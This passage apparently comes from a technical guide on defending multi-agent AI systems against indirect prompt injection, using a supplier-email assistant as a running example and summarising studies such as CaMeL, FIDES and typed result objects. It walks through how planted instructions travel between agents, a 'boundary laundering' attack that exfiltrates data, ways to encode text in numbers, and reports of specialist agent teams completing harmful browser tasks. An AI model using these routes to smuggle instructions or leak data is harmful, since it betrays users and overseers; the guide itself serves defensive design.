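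Copied context is also hard to take back, because a child that is already running keeps its own copy of a planted instruction even after someone deletes it from the parent. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of revoked text that each child would check before acting, sensitivity labels on parts of the parent's memory, and a registry that fixes each worker's tools when that worker starts. They argue for these defences from their formal model and do not report measurements of how well the defences work.

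One rule in the proposed registry would forbid a parent from granting a tool it doesn't hold itself. This would prevent an agent from gaining power by spawning a stronger child, but it would also rule out the mail assistant, whose orchestrator has no mail tools and calls workers that do. A developer can instead prevent the same escalation by fixing each worker's tools in advance and letting the orchestrator choose only which worker to call.

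### What a worker loses without the conversation

A worker that starts fresh may lack something it needs. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, measured this with an orchestrator that can only delegate a subtask or give the final answer. For each subtask it specifies an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model, and the software builds a worker from the four. The researchers took 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and changed only the context:

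| Context passed to the worker | Tasks solved, as reported |
|---|---|
| None beyond the instruction | 86% |
| Everything the orchestrator had | 84% |
| A selection made by the orchestrator | 96% |

According to Ruan and colleagues, workers without context missed clues from earlier steps, while those with the full history received too much irrelevant material. The paper's averages don't quite match its scores for GAIA's three difficulty levels, which imply 42 correct answers out of 50 (84%) with either no context or the full history, and 46 (92%) with selected context. Whichever figures are used, selected context gained only four to six tasks, and 50 tasks is a small sample.

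Full history brought no measurable benefit over none, so a designer can withhold it for security and lose little, at least on tasks like these. The selection that did help is riskier because the orchestrator's model writes it. If that model has already read a hostile report, the selection may include the planted sentence as relevant background. The experiment included no attacks, so it didn't measure how often this would happen.

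Using an orchestrator also costs more than using a single agent. With Gemini 3 Flash on the GAIA validation set, the full system solved 80.0% of tasks at an average of $0.79 each, while a simple single agent solved 49.1% at $0.07 each.

### Workers too narrow to recognise harm

Dividing a job can also hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to single agents and to several kinds of team. In the main browser test, GPT-4o received 100 harmful tasks and 42 legitimate ones:

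| Arrangement | Refused at planning | Harmful task completed | Legitimate task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 94% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 31% | 97.6% |

The executor could use the whole browser, while the specialists divided the browser actions among themselves. With four specialists, one navigated, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one clicked. Hagag and colleagues argue that a specialist sees only a fragment of the task, such as an instruction to click a button, and can't tell that the whole task is harmful. The teams with specialists also did slightly better on legitimate tasks than the single agent, so an ordinary test of usefulness would not have revealed the problem.

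The narrow view explains why so few specialists refused. With two specialists, only 2% of tasks ended in a refusal after delegation. But it doesn't explain the larger change, the fall in the orchestrator's refusals from 94% with one executor to 40% with two specialists, because the orchestrator received the whole request in every arrangement. The researchers suggest that an orchestrator does not assess a task's safety while dividing it up, which would leave no agent responsible for judging the whole task.

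Letting all the agents under the four-specialist orchestrator read the complete history did not lower GPT-4o's rate of harmful completion, which was 33% with the history and 31% without it. In a different arrangement, where agents passed work directly to one another and each could see the overall goal, the rate was 7%. That arrangement also changed who was in control, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the goal.

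Other models varied widely in the browser. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the harmful tasks in any arrangement and GPT-5.4 at most 3%, but Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists. In a test of writing malicious code, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks with any division of roles under an orchestrator. It was less safe on a set of 44 desktop tasks, completing 11.4% alone and 15.9% with one executor, a difference of two tasks. The effect of architecture seems to depend heavily on the model's training.

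The study tests malicious users, not indirect injection. In the browser test, the harmful goal is in the user's request, where the orchestrator can read it. With an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless and the harmful goal arrives later, through a worker. The 38% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Halden's email would succeed, and it is not evidence against giving the Reader and the Sender separate tools. The problem of a worker seeing only a fragment of the task still applies to injection in principle, because a Sender that sees only an address and some text can't check whether the user wanted that message sent.

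### Dividing the mail assistant

A designer could divide the mail assistant's tools and context in the following order:

1. **List what each tool exposes and changes.** Searching and opening mail expose an agent to outsiders' text and to private data. Sending mail has an effect outside the company. No agent should both read outsiders' mail and hold a tool that can send, because a single successful injection would then be enough to move data out.

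2. **Create only the workers that this separation needs.** OpenAI's *Agent definitions* recommends adding an agent only for separate ownership, instructions, tools or approval policies. The Reader and the Sender meet that test because their tools differ. A third worker that only tidied the Reader's prose would not, and it would give the planted sentence another chance to be reworded into something less suspicious.

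3. **Give the orchestrator no mail tools.** The Reader's reports can still mislead it, but without such tools it can act on a bad report only through a worker.

4. **Fix each worker's tools with an allowlist.** The developer sets the list, so no message from another agent can lengthen it. The Reader gets search and open, with read-only access to the mailbox. It gets no shell, web fetching, shared files or memory, and no way to start or message other agents. Claude Code has a trap here, because a worker with the general tool for starting agents can start any kind, even if its definition names only one.

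5. **Narrow the tools themselves.** The Reader's search can return only mail from known suppliers in the last month, which keeps payroll and legal correspondence out of a hijacked worker's reach. The Sender's tool can accept a name from the address book and look up the address itself. That closes the gap in the original version, where the tool could write to anyone.

6. **Start every worker with a fresh context, and add only what the job needs.** The Reader needs today's date and the list of suppliers to work out who is late. It does not need the rest of the user's conversation. The Sender needs the recipient and the text, but no emails. The software can also give it the user's original sentence, copied directly so that the orchestrator can't reword it. This gives the Sender something to compare the message with, at little risk, though the evidence that models use such context to catch harm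 is weak.

7. **Use a new Reader for each supplier and discard it afterwards.** Halden's email then never shares a window with a competitor's prices. A worker that the orchestrator resumes keeps its full history, including any hostile email. The cost is more model calls, and no Reader can compare two suppliers' messages.

8. **Limit each approval to one message.** If the Sender asks the user before writing to someone new, the answer should not also authorise the next message, which an injection may have changed.

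In Claude Code, the Reader's definition could begin like this, assuming that the company's mail server offers tools named `search` and `open`:

```yaml
---
name: reader
description: Finds late deliveries in supplier email
tools: mcp__mail__search, mcp__mail__open
omitClaudeMd: true
---
```

The third field is the allowlist, and the last field keeps the project's instruction files out of the worker's context. The limits on which emails the search returns have to be in the mail server's code, because this definition can't express them.

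With this division, a hijacked Reader can see only one supplier's recent mail and can't contact anyone outside. It can still send the orchestrator any content through its result object or an error report.

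## Designing the result object a worker returns

In the divided mail assistant, a hijacked Reader can still put any text in `note`, and the orchestrator's model will read that text before it chooses the next action. Hiding everything the Reader writes from the orchestrator would block the planted sentence, but it would limit the orchestrator to jobs that don't depend on what the emails contain. A less drastic design lets some kinds of value through, and the designer has to work out which kinds can't hold a command.

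### Hiding the worker's text behind a name

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models with ordinary software between them. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The software, which Willison calls the controller, keeps untrusted text in opaque variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

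1. The privileged model asks for the latest email under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`, and the controller swaps in the summary as it displays the reply.

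An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but can't influence which tools the privileged model calls, because that model's context contains only the two names.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in the controller could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. The user still reads the summary, and it could trick them into pasting private data into an attacker's website. Willison has since written that CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses another flaw in the pattern.

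In the mail assistant, the orchestrator would be the privileged model and the Reader would be the quarantined one. The request "Tell Julie which suppliers are late" would still work, because the Reader would write the list, the software would store it, and the Sender's tool would insert it into the email without the orchestrator reading it. However, "If Halden is more than five days late, order from Northfield" would not work, because the orchestrator would have to read how late Halden is to decide whether to order.

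### Jobs that need the hidden text

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, distinguish data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of actions (tool calls and a final response) would complete it whatever the system's data is. Otherwise it is data-dependent, and an agent has to learn something about the data to choose its next step.

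The Microsoft researchers sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack applications. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. How much a designer loses by hiding everything therefore depends heavily on the job.

They also built a system called FIDES, which stores untrusted values in variables and adds two ways of using them. A quarantined model can answer questions about a variable, and the main model can open a variable and read it. With GPT-4o and no attacks, three designs completed the following shares of tasks:

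| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Opaque variables only | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |

Opaque variables alone lowered performance by an average of about 38 percentage points. Some of that drop occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with variables, such as confusing their names. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES came within about 6% of the ordinary agent's performance.

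The attacks had 152 genuine successes against the ordinary agent, none against opaque variables alone, and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. Those 21 succeeded because the main model could open a variable, read the raw text into its own context and continue working. FIDES can also check each tool call against a policy based on where the data came from, and no attack succeeded with those checks on. A designer who uses opaque variables should therefore be wary of adding a tool that reveals them.

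### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

Willison made one exception to his rule, which is that if the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. In September 2025 Jacob and colleagues extended this exception to all the closed types, including numbers, calling the method type-directed privilege separation. Other text stays in opaque variables or goes to a human reviewer, and no agent that selects actions reads it.

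A true-or-false value is the easiest to defend. It selects between two branches the developer has already considered, so an attacker may force the wrong branch but can't add a new one. A fixed list extends this to more branches, and the developer writes every word in it that the orchestrator's model reads.

The wording of the options still matters. Costa and colleagues suggest a list of tasks the agent could perform next, including scheduling a meeting and forwarding an email. An attacker who controls the quarantined model could then choose "forward the email". Options that describe the email's content, such as "the delivery is late", leave the choice of action to the orchestrator.

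Numbers are safe because a quantity, such as a `days_late` of 6, doesn't name a tool or a recipient. They are less safe if they can be any size, because software can turn any text into one long number by giving each character a code. The orchestrator's model would have to decode the number before it could follow the hidden text, which seems unlikely, but setting a minimum and maximum removes the possibility for integers. Decimals also need a limit on their number of digits.

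Lists of closed values need a maximum length for the same reason. Each number from 0 to 127 is harmless by itself, but a list of two hundred of them can encode a paragraph in ASCII. A list of choices can do the same if the options include single letters.

### Three agents rebuilt with typed results

Jacob and colleagues rebuilt three agents in this way and compared each with an undefended version. They published two sets of results for the bug-fixing agent:

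| Agent | What the quarantined agent returns | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two integers per review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar | Time slots from a fixed list | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing, earlier version | A file number and line numbers | 49.7%, 14.6% | 94.3%, 0% |
| Bug fixing, later version | The location of the bug and related code | 68.3%, 45% | 98.9%, 0% |

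The shopping agent used GPT-4o to find products in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million items and 500 test instructions. The attacker, a reviewer, added an injection to one review to stop the agent from buying a competitor's product. In the defended version, a quarantined model turned each review into two integers, and the agent used the median across reviews. A hijacked model could still give one review a false score, but the median limits the effect as long as most reviews are honest.

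WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated them with GPT-4o. The shopping instructions specify a product's features and price, which the agent can check without reading reviews. The unchanged completion rate is therefore weak evidence that two integers can replace a review when a buyer cares about the review's details.

The calendar agent, also based on GPT-4o, arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker was the other person in each pair, who tried to get the agent to reply with the user's whole calendar. In the defended version, a quarantined agent reads the email but can't see the calendar. It returns proposed times from a fixed set of one-hour slots, and the agent that can read the calendar sees only those times. The quarantined agent also extracts a description of the meeting, such as the topic and a video link, which the software stores in an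 opaque variable and later inserts into the calendar entry.

Jacob and colleagues consider the Dual LLM pattern too restrictive for all three agents, which is true if no information may return. But Willison's exception for fixed categories seems to cover the calendar's time slots, so the paper's main advance is the use of numbers and a working test of the whole design.

The attacker targeted the bug-fixing agent by adding a request for an unrelated file to a bug report. The earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4 on 247 reports. Its quarantined agent read each report and a read-only copy of the code, then returned a file's position in a sorted list and the relevant line numbers. Ordinary software checked these values. A second agent, which never saw the report, then inspected that part of the code, wrote a fix and ran the tests.

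The bug-fixing agent was the only one that lost much utility, because it has to understand what is wrong as well as where. A bug report might specify that a function should return an empty list instead of an error, which a file number can't express. The calendar agent can book a meeting knowing only the time, and it can copy the description without understanding it.

In the later version, the quarantined agent also identified related code, such as code that may call the faulty part or help explain it. The defended agent completed tasks at about two thirds of the undefended agent's rate, up from less than a third in the earlier version. The richer result probably helped, but the undefended agent improved as well, so the interface can't be the only thing that changed. If the first set of typed fields reduces utility too much, a designer can therefore try adding more closed fields before allowing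 free text.

### Counting what a result can carry

A designer can compare result objects by counting how many different messages each one allows. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the relevant formula from information theory. When a channel adds no noise, its capacity in bits is log₂ of the number of outputs that can reach the receiver. The total number of possible results is the product of the number of values in each field, so the capacities add up:

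*C* = log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + … + log₂ *n*ₖ

Here *n*₁ is the number of values that the first field permits, and so on up to the last field, *k*. For a result with three small fields, and for a text field of 200 characters, the capacities are:

| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
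| The three fields together | 176 | 7.5 bits |
| 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

A designer could list all 176 possible versions of the small result and decide how the orchestrator should respond to each, but could not do the same for the text field.

The result object's capacity also limits how much a hijacked worker can leak through it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) discusses the same principle for model weights, where an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves the data centre. If the Reader had seen a secret price, one small result could distinguish at most 176 prices. Ten results together could carry 75 bits, so the limit has to cover all the calls in a job. These figures exclude what someone could learn from the timing or number of messages.

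For text, 1,300 bits is an upper limit, because most 200-character strings are gibberish and ordinary language carries much less information. More importantly, a field's capacity doesn't measure how much harm it can do. A field named `approve_payment` carries one bit and could cost the company a lot of money. A 64-bit integer can carry more information than the text "send it" (about 46 bits), but only the text reads as a command. The designer therefore needs to limit both the number of possible values and the kind of value.

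FIDES security policies can take into account how much information a value can carry. Each value has a label that records its type and whether it came from an untrusted source. The types range from Booleans, through values chosen from a fixed list, to strings. A policy can let an untrusted Boolean influence an important action, because it carries only one bit, while blocking an untrusted string.

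Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. The quarantined model answers true or false, and the main model reads the answer. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading them. They describe a true-or-false value as unlikely, rather than unable, to cause an injection. They also left enforced output types out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. FIDES's clean record is therefore evidence for its policy checks but little evidence for typed results.

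### Typed questions and approved text

A developer can choose the fields in advance, as Jacob and colleagues did, or let the agent choose them while it works. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for web agents. The software replaces each part of a page that an outsider could have written, such as a review or a comment, with a labelled placeholder. When the agent asks a quarantined model a question about a placeholder, the agent specifies whether the answer should be true or false, an integer, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list.

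The agent writes the question and the options without reading the hidden text, so the attacker can't choose the type. But with unlimited questions, the agent might reconstruct the text letter by letter. The software therefore limits the agent to five questions per placeholder in each task and ten options per list, and it requires a minimum and maximum for every number. Five choices from ten options carry about 17 bits of information.

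The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required information from untrusted text. The agents did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Masking badly hurt GPT-4o's performance in 2025, but newer models evidently handle it much better, at least when they can ask typed questions.

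Typed answers were enough for most of 41 kinds of task on the code-hosting platform GitLab. Agents declared four kinds unsolvable, all of which needed free text, such as a contributor's name or the contents of a file. For these, the researchers added a fallback in which the quarantined model drafts a free-text answer. The user sees the draft beside the question and the original content, and can approve, edit or reject it before the agent reads it. With this fallback, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking.

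The fallback protects the agent only if the user never approves malicious text. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would tire of such requests and click "OK" as fast as possible. Approval may work for a few unusual tasks, but a buyer who has to approve notes from every supplier each morning will probably stop reading them.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested injections with 12 goals against Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and never with masking. The first two figures each have a margin of error of eight percentage points, so the test gives only a rough idea of how much masking helped. When the researchers wrongly marked one untrusted element as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded, because typed answers protect an agent only from text that the software knows to be untrusted.

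### Fields that are less closed than they look

JSON has no date type, so a date usually travels as a string and isn't automatically as safe as a number. The receiving software should parse it, reject anything that isn't a real date and write it out again in a single format. A date in any year from 1 to 9999 carries about 22 bits of information, and a date within the next year carries fewer than 9. An email that promises delivery "once the kiln is working" contains no date, so the schema also needs a way to report that a date is missing.

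The risk of an identifier carrying injected instructions depends on who chooses it. The company issues its own order numbers, so its software can look each one up and reject any that don't exist. Outsiders choose usernames, file names and web addresses, and they can write a sentence using only letters and underscores. Nikolić and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a username saying that the account belongs to the person the user meant. In their system, only the quarantined model sees the username, though it might wrongly confirm the match. A result object with a `username` field would show that text to the orchestrator too.

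Software can also build a fixed list from untrusted text. Suppose the Reader must pick the most relevant email, and the program fills the schema's `enum` with the subject lines in the inbox. The Reader's answer would pass validation, but Halden could have written the chosen subject line. A safer schema would use the numbers 1 to 20 as the options, which would keep the subject lines out of the orchestrator's context.

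A long list can carry a lot of information even if each result in it is small. If the Reader can return 50 results, each with one of three suppliers and a delay of 0 to 180 days, the list can carry about 450 bits, roughly as much as 70 printable characters. If the software instead requires exactly one delay for each supplier, in a fixed order, the total falls to 22.5 bits.

The least obvious problem is an integer that points to text. In the bug-fixing agent, the privileged agent uses a file number to choose which file to open. This is safe only if the attacker can't write to that file. If an outsider had earlier contributed code with a planted comment, a valid file number could lead the privileged agent to read that comment. In the mail assistant, a field such as `message_number` is harmless until someone gives the orchestrator a tool that opens the message. The designer should therefore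 check what text each identifier points to, who can write that text and which model will read it.

### Testing OpenAI's advice

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs between the steps of a workflow, such as "enums, fixed schemas, required field names". It says these outputs "eliminate freeform channels that attackers can exploit to smuggle instructions or data".

The original schema for the Reader's result has all three features, yet the planted sentence still gets through in the `note` field. Of the three, only the `enum` restricts the words an attacker can use.

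The promise about data is also too strong. A hijacked worker can encode private information in its choice of permitted values, although small fields limit how much it can send. Later on the same page, OpenAI suggests extracting "enums or validated JSON" from outside sources, which again treats restricted values and valid formats as equivalent. OpenAI is more accurate at the end of the page, where it cautions that structured outputs and isolation reduce the risk but don't fully remove it.

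More precisely, every field that a tool-using model reads should have a closed type and a limited range and number of values, and all other text should stay in variables that the model can't read.

### Redesigning the Reader's result

The redesigned result has six fields instead of three, but the Reader's model controls only four of the values that the orchestrator sees:

| Field | Who sets it | Permitted values |
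|---|---|---|
| `supplier` | Software | The supplier named in the Reader's task |
| `status` | Reader | `late`, `on_time`, `no_update`, `cannot_tell` |
| `days_late` | Reader | A whole number from 0 to 180 |
| `cause` | Reader | `production`, `materials`, `transport`, `payment`, `other`, `not_given` |
| `suspicious` | Reader | True or false |
| `note` | Software | The name of a stored text, such as `note_1` |

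The software can fill in `supplier` because each Reader now handles one supplier's mail. The software selects that mail by the sender's address, and Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate this address with a standard called DMARC. Halden's email can therefore no longer cause a Reader to report a delay under Northfield's name.

The `cannot_tell` option gives the Reader a valid answer when the emails are unclear. Without it, the Reader would be more likely to invent a status. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several requests, uses a similar rule. It instructs its quarantined model, which has no tools, to return the schema's explicit failure value, if there is one, when it can't complete the task.

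The Reader's result object has no field for technical errors, because an email can imitate an error message. If the mail server fails, the server's software should report a fixed error code. If the Reader refuses, runs out of space or returns an invalid object, the software should discard the Reader's output and send `cannot_tell`.

The whole number in `days_late` replaces the new delivery date that used to be in the note. The company's records show the order was due on 8 May, so the software can add six days and get 14 May. The receiving program should check that the number does not exceed 180.

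The options in `cause` describe the supplier's explanation and never suggest an action. "Kiln repair" becomes `production`, which loses some detail but is enough for the orchestrator to group the delays or choose another supplier.

The `suspicious` field lets the Reader report that an email seems to contain instructions for an AI system. A hijacked Reader could set the field to `false`, so the orchestrator should treat `true` as a reason to stop but should not take `false` as evidence that the email is safe.

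The Reader can still write a note, but the software replaces it with a name before the result reaches the orchestrator. The user can open the note as a quotation from Halden, with any links disabled. The software should treat the Reader's reasoning the same way. The quarantined model that Nikolić and colleagues used writes a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, and their software forwards only the answer.

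For Halden's email, the orchestrator now receives this object:

```json
{
  "supplier": "halden",
  "status": "late",
  "days_late": 6,
  "cause": "production",
  "suspicious": true,
  "note": "note_1"
}
```

The Reader's four fields allow 4 × 181 × 6 × 2 = 8,688 combinations, or about 13 bits, compared with about 1,300 bits for a 200-character note. A hijacked Reader can still pick a false combination, but it can't write its own sentence. If the user asks which suppliers have broken equipment, the cause `production` is too vague to answer. The orchestrator would have to call a Reader again with a true-or-false question about equipment, or the designer could add `equipment` to the list of causes.

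## Designing the task object an orchestrator sends

The redesigned result keeps Halden's wording away from the orchestrator's model, but the Sender's task object still has a free-text `body`. Suppose Julie wants to know why the delivery is late, and the software replaces the name `note_1` with the stored note as it builds that object. The planted sentence then reaches the Sender's model, the only one that can send mail, without passing through the orchestrator's model.

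### Why a task has more authority than a result

The orchestrator receives a worker's result as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority than the user's words. But a worker receives its task where it expects the user's request. An orchestrator that ignores an instruction planted in a result can therefore still turn it into an order by quoting it in the next task. A worker that starts with a fresh context hasn't seen the user's request, so it can't check the order against it.

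In OpenAI's beta multi-agent feature for its recent models, the orchestrator's model creates a worker and assigns its first task with an action called `spawn_agent`. All the agents share the tools that the developer lists in the request, so a planted sentence in any worker's task could trigger any of those tools. The mail assistant couldn't rely on this feature alone, because its Reader and Sender need different tools.

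### Auditing a recommended handoff schema

Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas*, a training page for developers, lists seven required fields for passing work between agents at an example investment firm. Several of them accept any wording:

| Field | Can it carry an outsider's words? | Closed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Yes | A choice from the jobs the receiving agent does |
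| Context summary | Yes, and it reports what the sending agent has read | Separate numbers and fixed choices |
| Source agent ID | Yes, if a model writes it | A name that the software fills in |
| Confidence level | No, if the software enforces the range of 0.0 to 1.0 | The same number, with a limit on its digits |
| Reason for handoff | Yes | A choice from fixed reasons |
| Expected output format | Yes, if it is prose | The name of a schema the developer wrote |
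| Timeout constraint | No, if it is a number | A number of seconds with a maximum |

In Microsoft's example, one agent reads a company's annual filing. If the company earns much of its revenue abroad, the agent hands the task to a currency specialist, along with the company's name, the percentage of foreign revenue, the main markets and the reporting currency. The percentage is already a number, and lists of allowed country and currency codes would restrict the markets and reporting currency. A registration number that the software looks up could replace the company's name.

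However, closing the fields would not protect this system. The page recommends that the receiving agent validate the schema, but Microsoft explains that the schema in its example code works "through agent instructions rather than a validation class", so no program rejects a message that breaks it. The framework also sends the full conversation history to every agent after each turn, even when the developer restricts which agents can hand over to which. Microsoft says this avoids losing context, but, like an unfiltered handoff in OpenAI's toolkit, it lets an injection in the history reach the next agent even if the fields are closed.

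### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the user's instructions from outside text more reliably. It extends the Dual LLM pattern and fixes a flaw in it that Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the privileged model has the quarantined model extract a recipient's address from a document, an injection can substitute the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it.

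Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to find the contact's address in Halden's latest email and ask that person to confirm the delivery date. A single agent protected by CaMeL would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools. It keeps the results in variables that the planning model never reads.
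3. Where the program needs to understand text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from an email inherits the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy.

The program could be:

```python
email = get_latest_email(supplier="halden")
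address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Please confirm the delivery date.")
```

Halden's email can't add a fourth line. This property is called control-flow integrity, which means the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows. The plan comes only from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs.

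Control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee that `address` is the right address. The policy checks that, for example by allowing `send_email` only when the recipient comes from a trusted source and asking the user otherwise. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the same division, in which isolating the planner protects the choice of actions and the labels protect the values.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, which can block a lot of legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. The models completed 67% and 71% of the runs without policies, and both completed 37.5% with them. With policies, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but without them it had already stopped 239 of 240 attacks with GPT-5.2 and 378 of 382 with MiMo-v2.5.

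### An attack on three protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system is safe if each of its agents runs CaMeL. They built the database version of the mail assistant, with an orchestrator, an SQL agent that queries a database, and a Notification agent that can send Slack messages and email. GPT-5.2 did the planning and the quarantined reading in all three, and they set no security policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants' information on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

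1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program that asks the SQL agent for the records, has a quarantined model summarise them and passes the summary to the Notification agent.
2. The SQL agent's planner wrote a single query. The records, including the planted instruction, went into a variable that no planner read.
3. The quarantined model summarised the records, and the injection survived the summary.
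4. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the Notification agent to send it to Julie, and passed on the whole sentence as the task.
5. The Notification agent's planner read the task as its user's request. It wrote a program that sends the Slack message and also emails the data to the outside address.
6. The Notification agent's interpreter ran that program exactly as written.

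The injection did not change the orchestrator's or the SQL agent's program. The Notification agent also followed a plan made from its user's request, but part of that request came from the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues coined the term "boundary laundering" for this, and it happened even though every agent ran CaMeL.

A policy inside the Notification agent would probably not have helped. Its planner copied the attacker's address from the task into the program, so the interpreter would have treated the address as coming from the "user" instead of the database. A policy can only work here if the task includes a label for the text's source.

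Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. When the researchers rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK system with CaMeL in every agent, none of five attempts succeeded. The attack needs the query worker, which reads the injection first, to open a private table that its plan doesn't mention, and CaMeL prevents the injection from adding that action. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

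Peters-Gill and colleagues also offer a proof that any tree-shaped system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if every agent has it individually.

The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough that a request can make any of them use one of its tools and return the result. A request must also be able to make any agent use one tool and then use the same tool or another with an input that depends on the first result. Calling another agent counts as using a tool.

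Because the system has at least two agents, the agent with the untrusted tool has either a child or a parent.

- **It has a child.** By the assumption, some request makes the agent use the untrusted tool and then give its child an instruction that depends on the result. The child makes its plan from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.
- **It has a parent.** The parent can ask the agent to use the tool and return the result. The parent can then call the same agent again, with an instruction that depends on the first answer. The agent's second plan now depends on untrusted data.

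This can therefore happen with only one worker. In the mail assistant, the orchestrator might ask the Reader about Halden and receive a note that mentions a kiln. It might then ask the Reader to search for other emails about "Kiln repair, new date 14 May", with the planted sentence included after the date. The Reader had to read that sentence as data the first time, but now receives it as part of a request.

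The claim is only that a vulnerable request exists, not that most requests are vulnerable or that attacks usually work. It also depends on agents accepting instructions in any wording. If the Sender accepted only four listed tasks, Halden's email could still affect which one the orchestrator chose, but the designer could write out all four possible plans in advance. Closed task fields therefore avoid the problem in the proof by making the workers less flexible.

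### Two fields and one rule

For workers that need instructions in ordinary language, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits each task object into two fields. The worker's planner reads the instruction in the `message` field but can't read the named values in the `variables` field. The worker's program fetches each value by name as it runs, using the `get_variable` tool.

Multi-CaMeL's interpreter enforces a rule that `message` must not depend on any tool's output. It also keeps each value's labels when the value passes between agents, so a policy in the Sender can still take into account that some text came from Halden.

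The rule on `message` is enough for control-flow integrity across the whole system. The orchestrator's program and every `message` in it come only from the user's request. Each worker's planner receives only one of these messages, so the worker's program also comes from trusted text. Replacing every call to a worker with that worker's program gives one large plan, written without input from any email.

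The two fields provide no protection without the rule. Both of these objects fit the same schema:

```json
{
  "message": "Email the report to the recipient.",
  "variables": {"recipient": "var_1", "report": "var_2"}
}
```

```json
{
  "message": "Email Julie: Halden is 6 days late. [planted sentence]",
  "variables": {}
}
```

A schema validator can check that both strings are valid, but not where their words came from. Telling the orchestrator's model to put outside text in `variables` makes the first version more likely but doesn't rule out the second. Only software that tracks each value from its source can rule it out. The multi-CaMeL experiments don't test the two fields without enforcement, so they don't show how often models would follow the instruction on their own.

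The rule covers every tool, so a program can't put today's date in `message` if the date came from a calendar tool, although it can pass the date as a variable. The rule also doesn't suit an orchestrator whose model reads each result before deciding what to do next, because everything that model writes after the first result depends on a tool's output. Such an orchestrator could instead choose `message` from sentences the developer wrote in advance, which makes the field a closed type.

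### Rewriting the Sender's task

If the mail assistant's orchestrator plans first, the request "Tell Julie which suppliers are late" becomes a program like this:

```python
results = [reader(supplier=s) for s in SUPPLIERS]
report = write_report(results)
sender(
    message="Email the report to the recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": "julie", "report": report},
)
```

`write_report` is ordinary code that lists the late suppliers, the number of days and the cause, and adds each supplier's note as a quotation. The Sender receives the first of the two objects above, and the software keeps a record of what each variable stands for:

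| Variable | Value | Provenance label |
|---|---|---|
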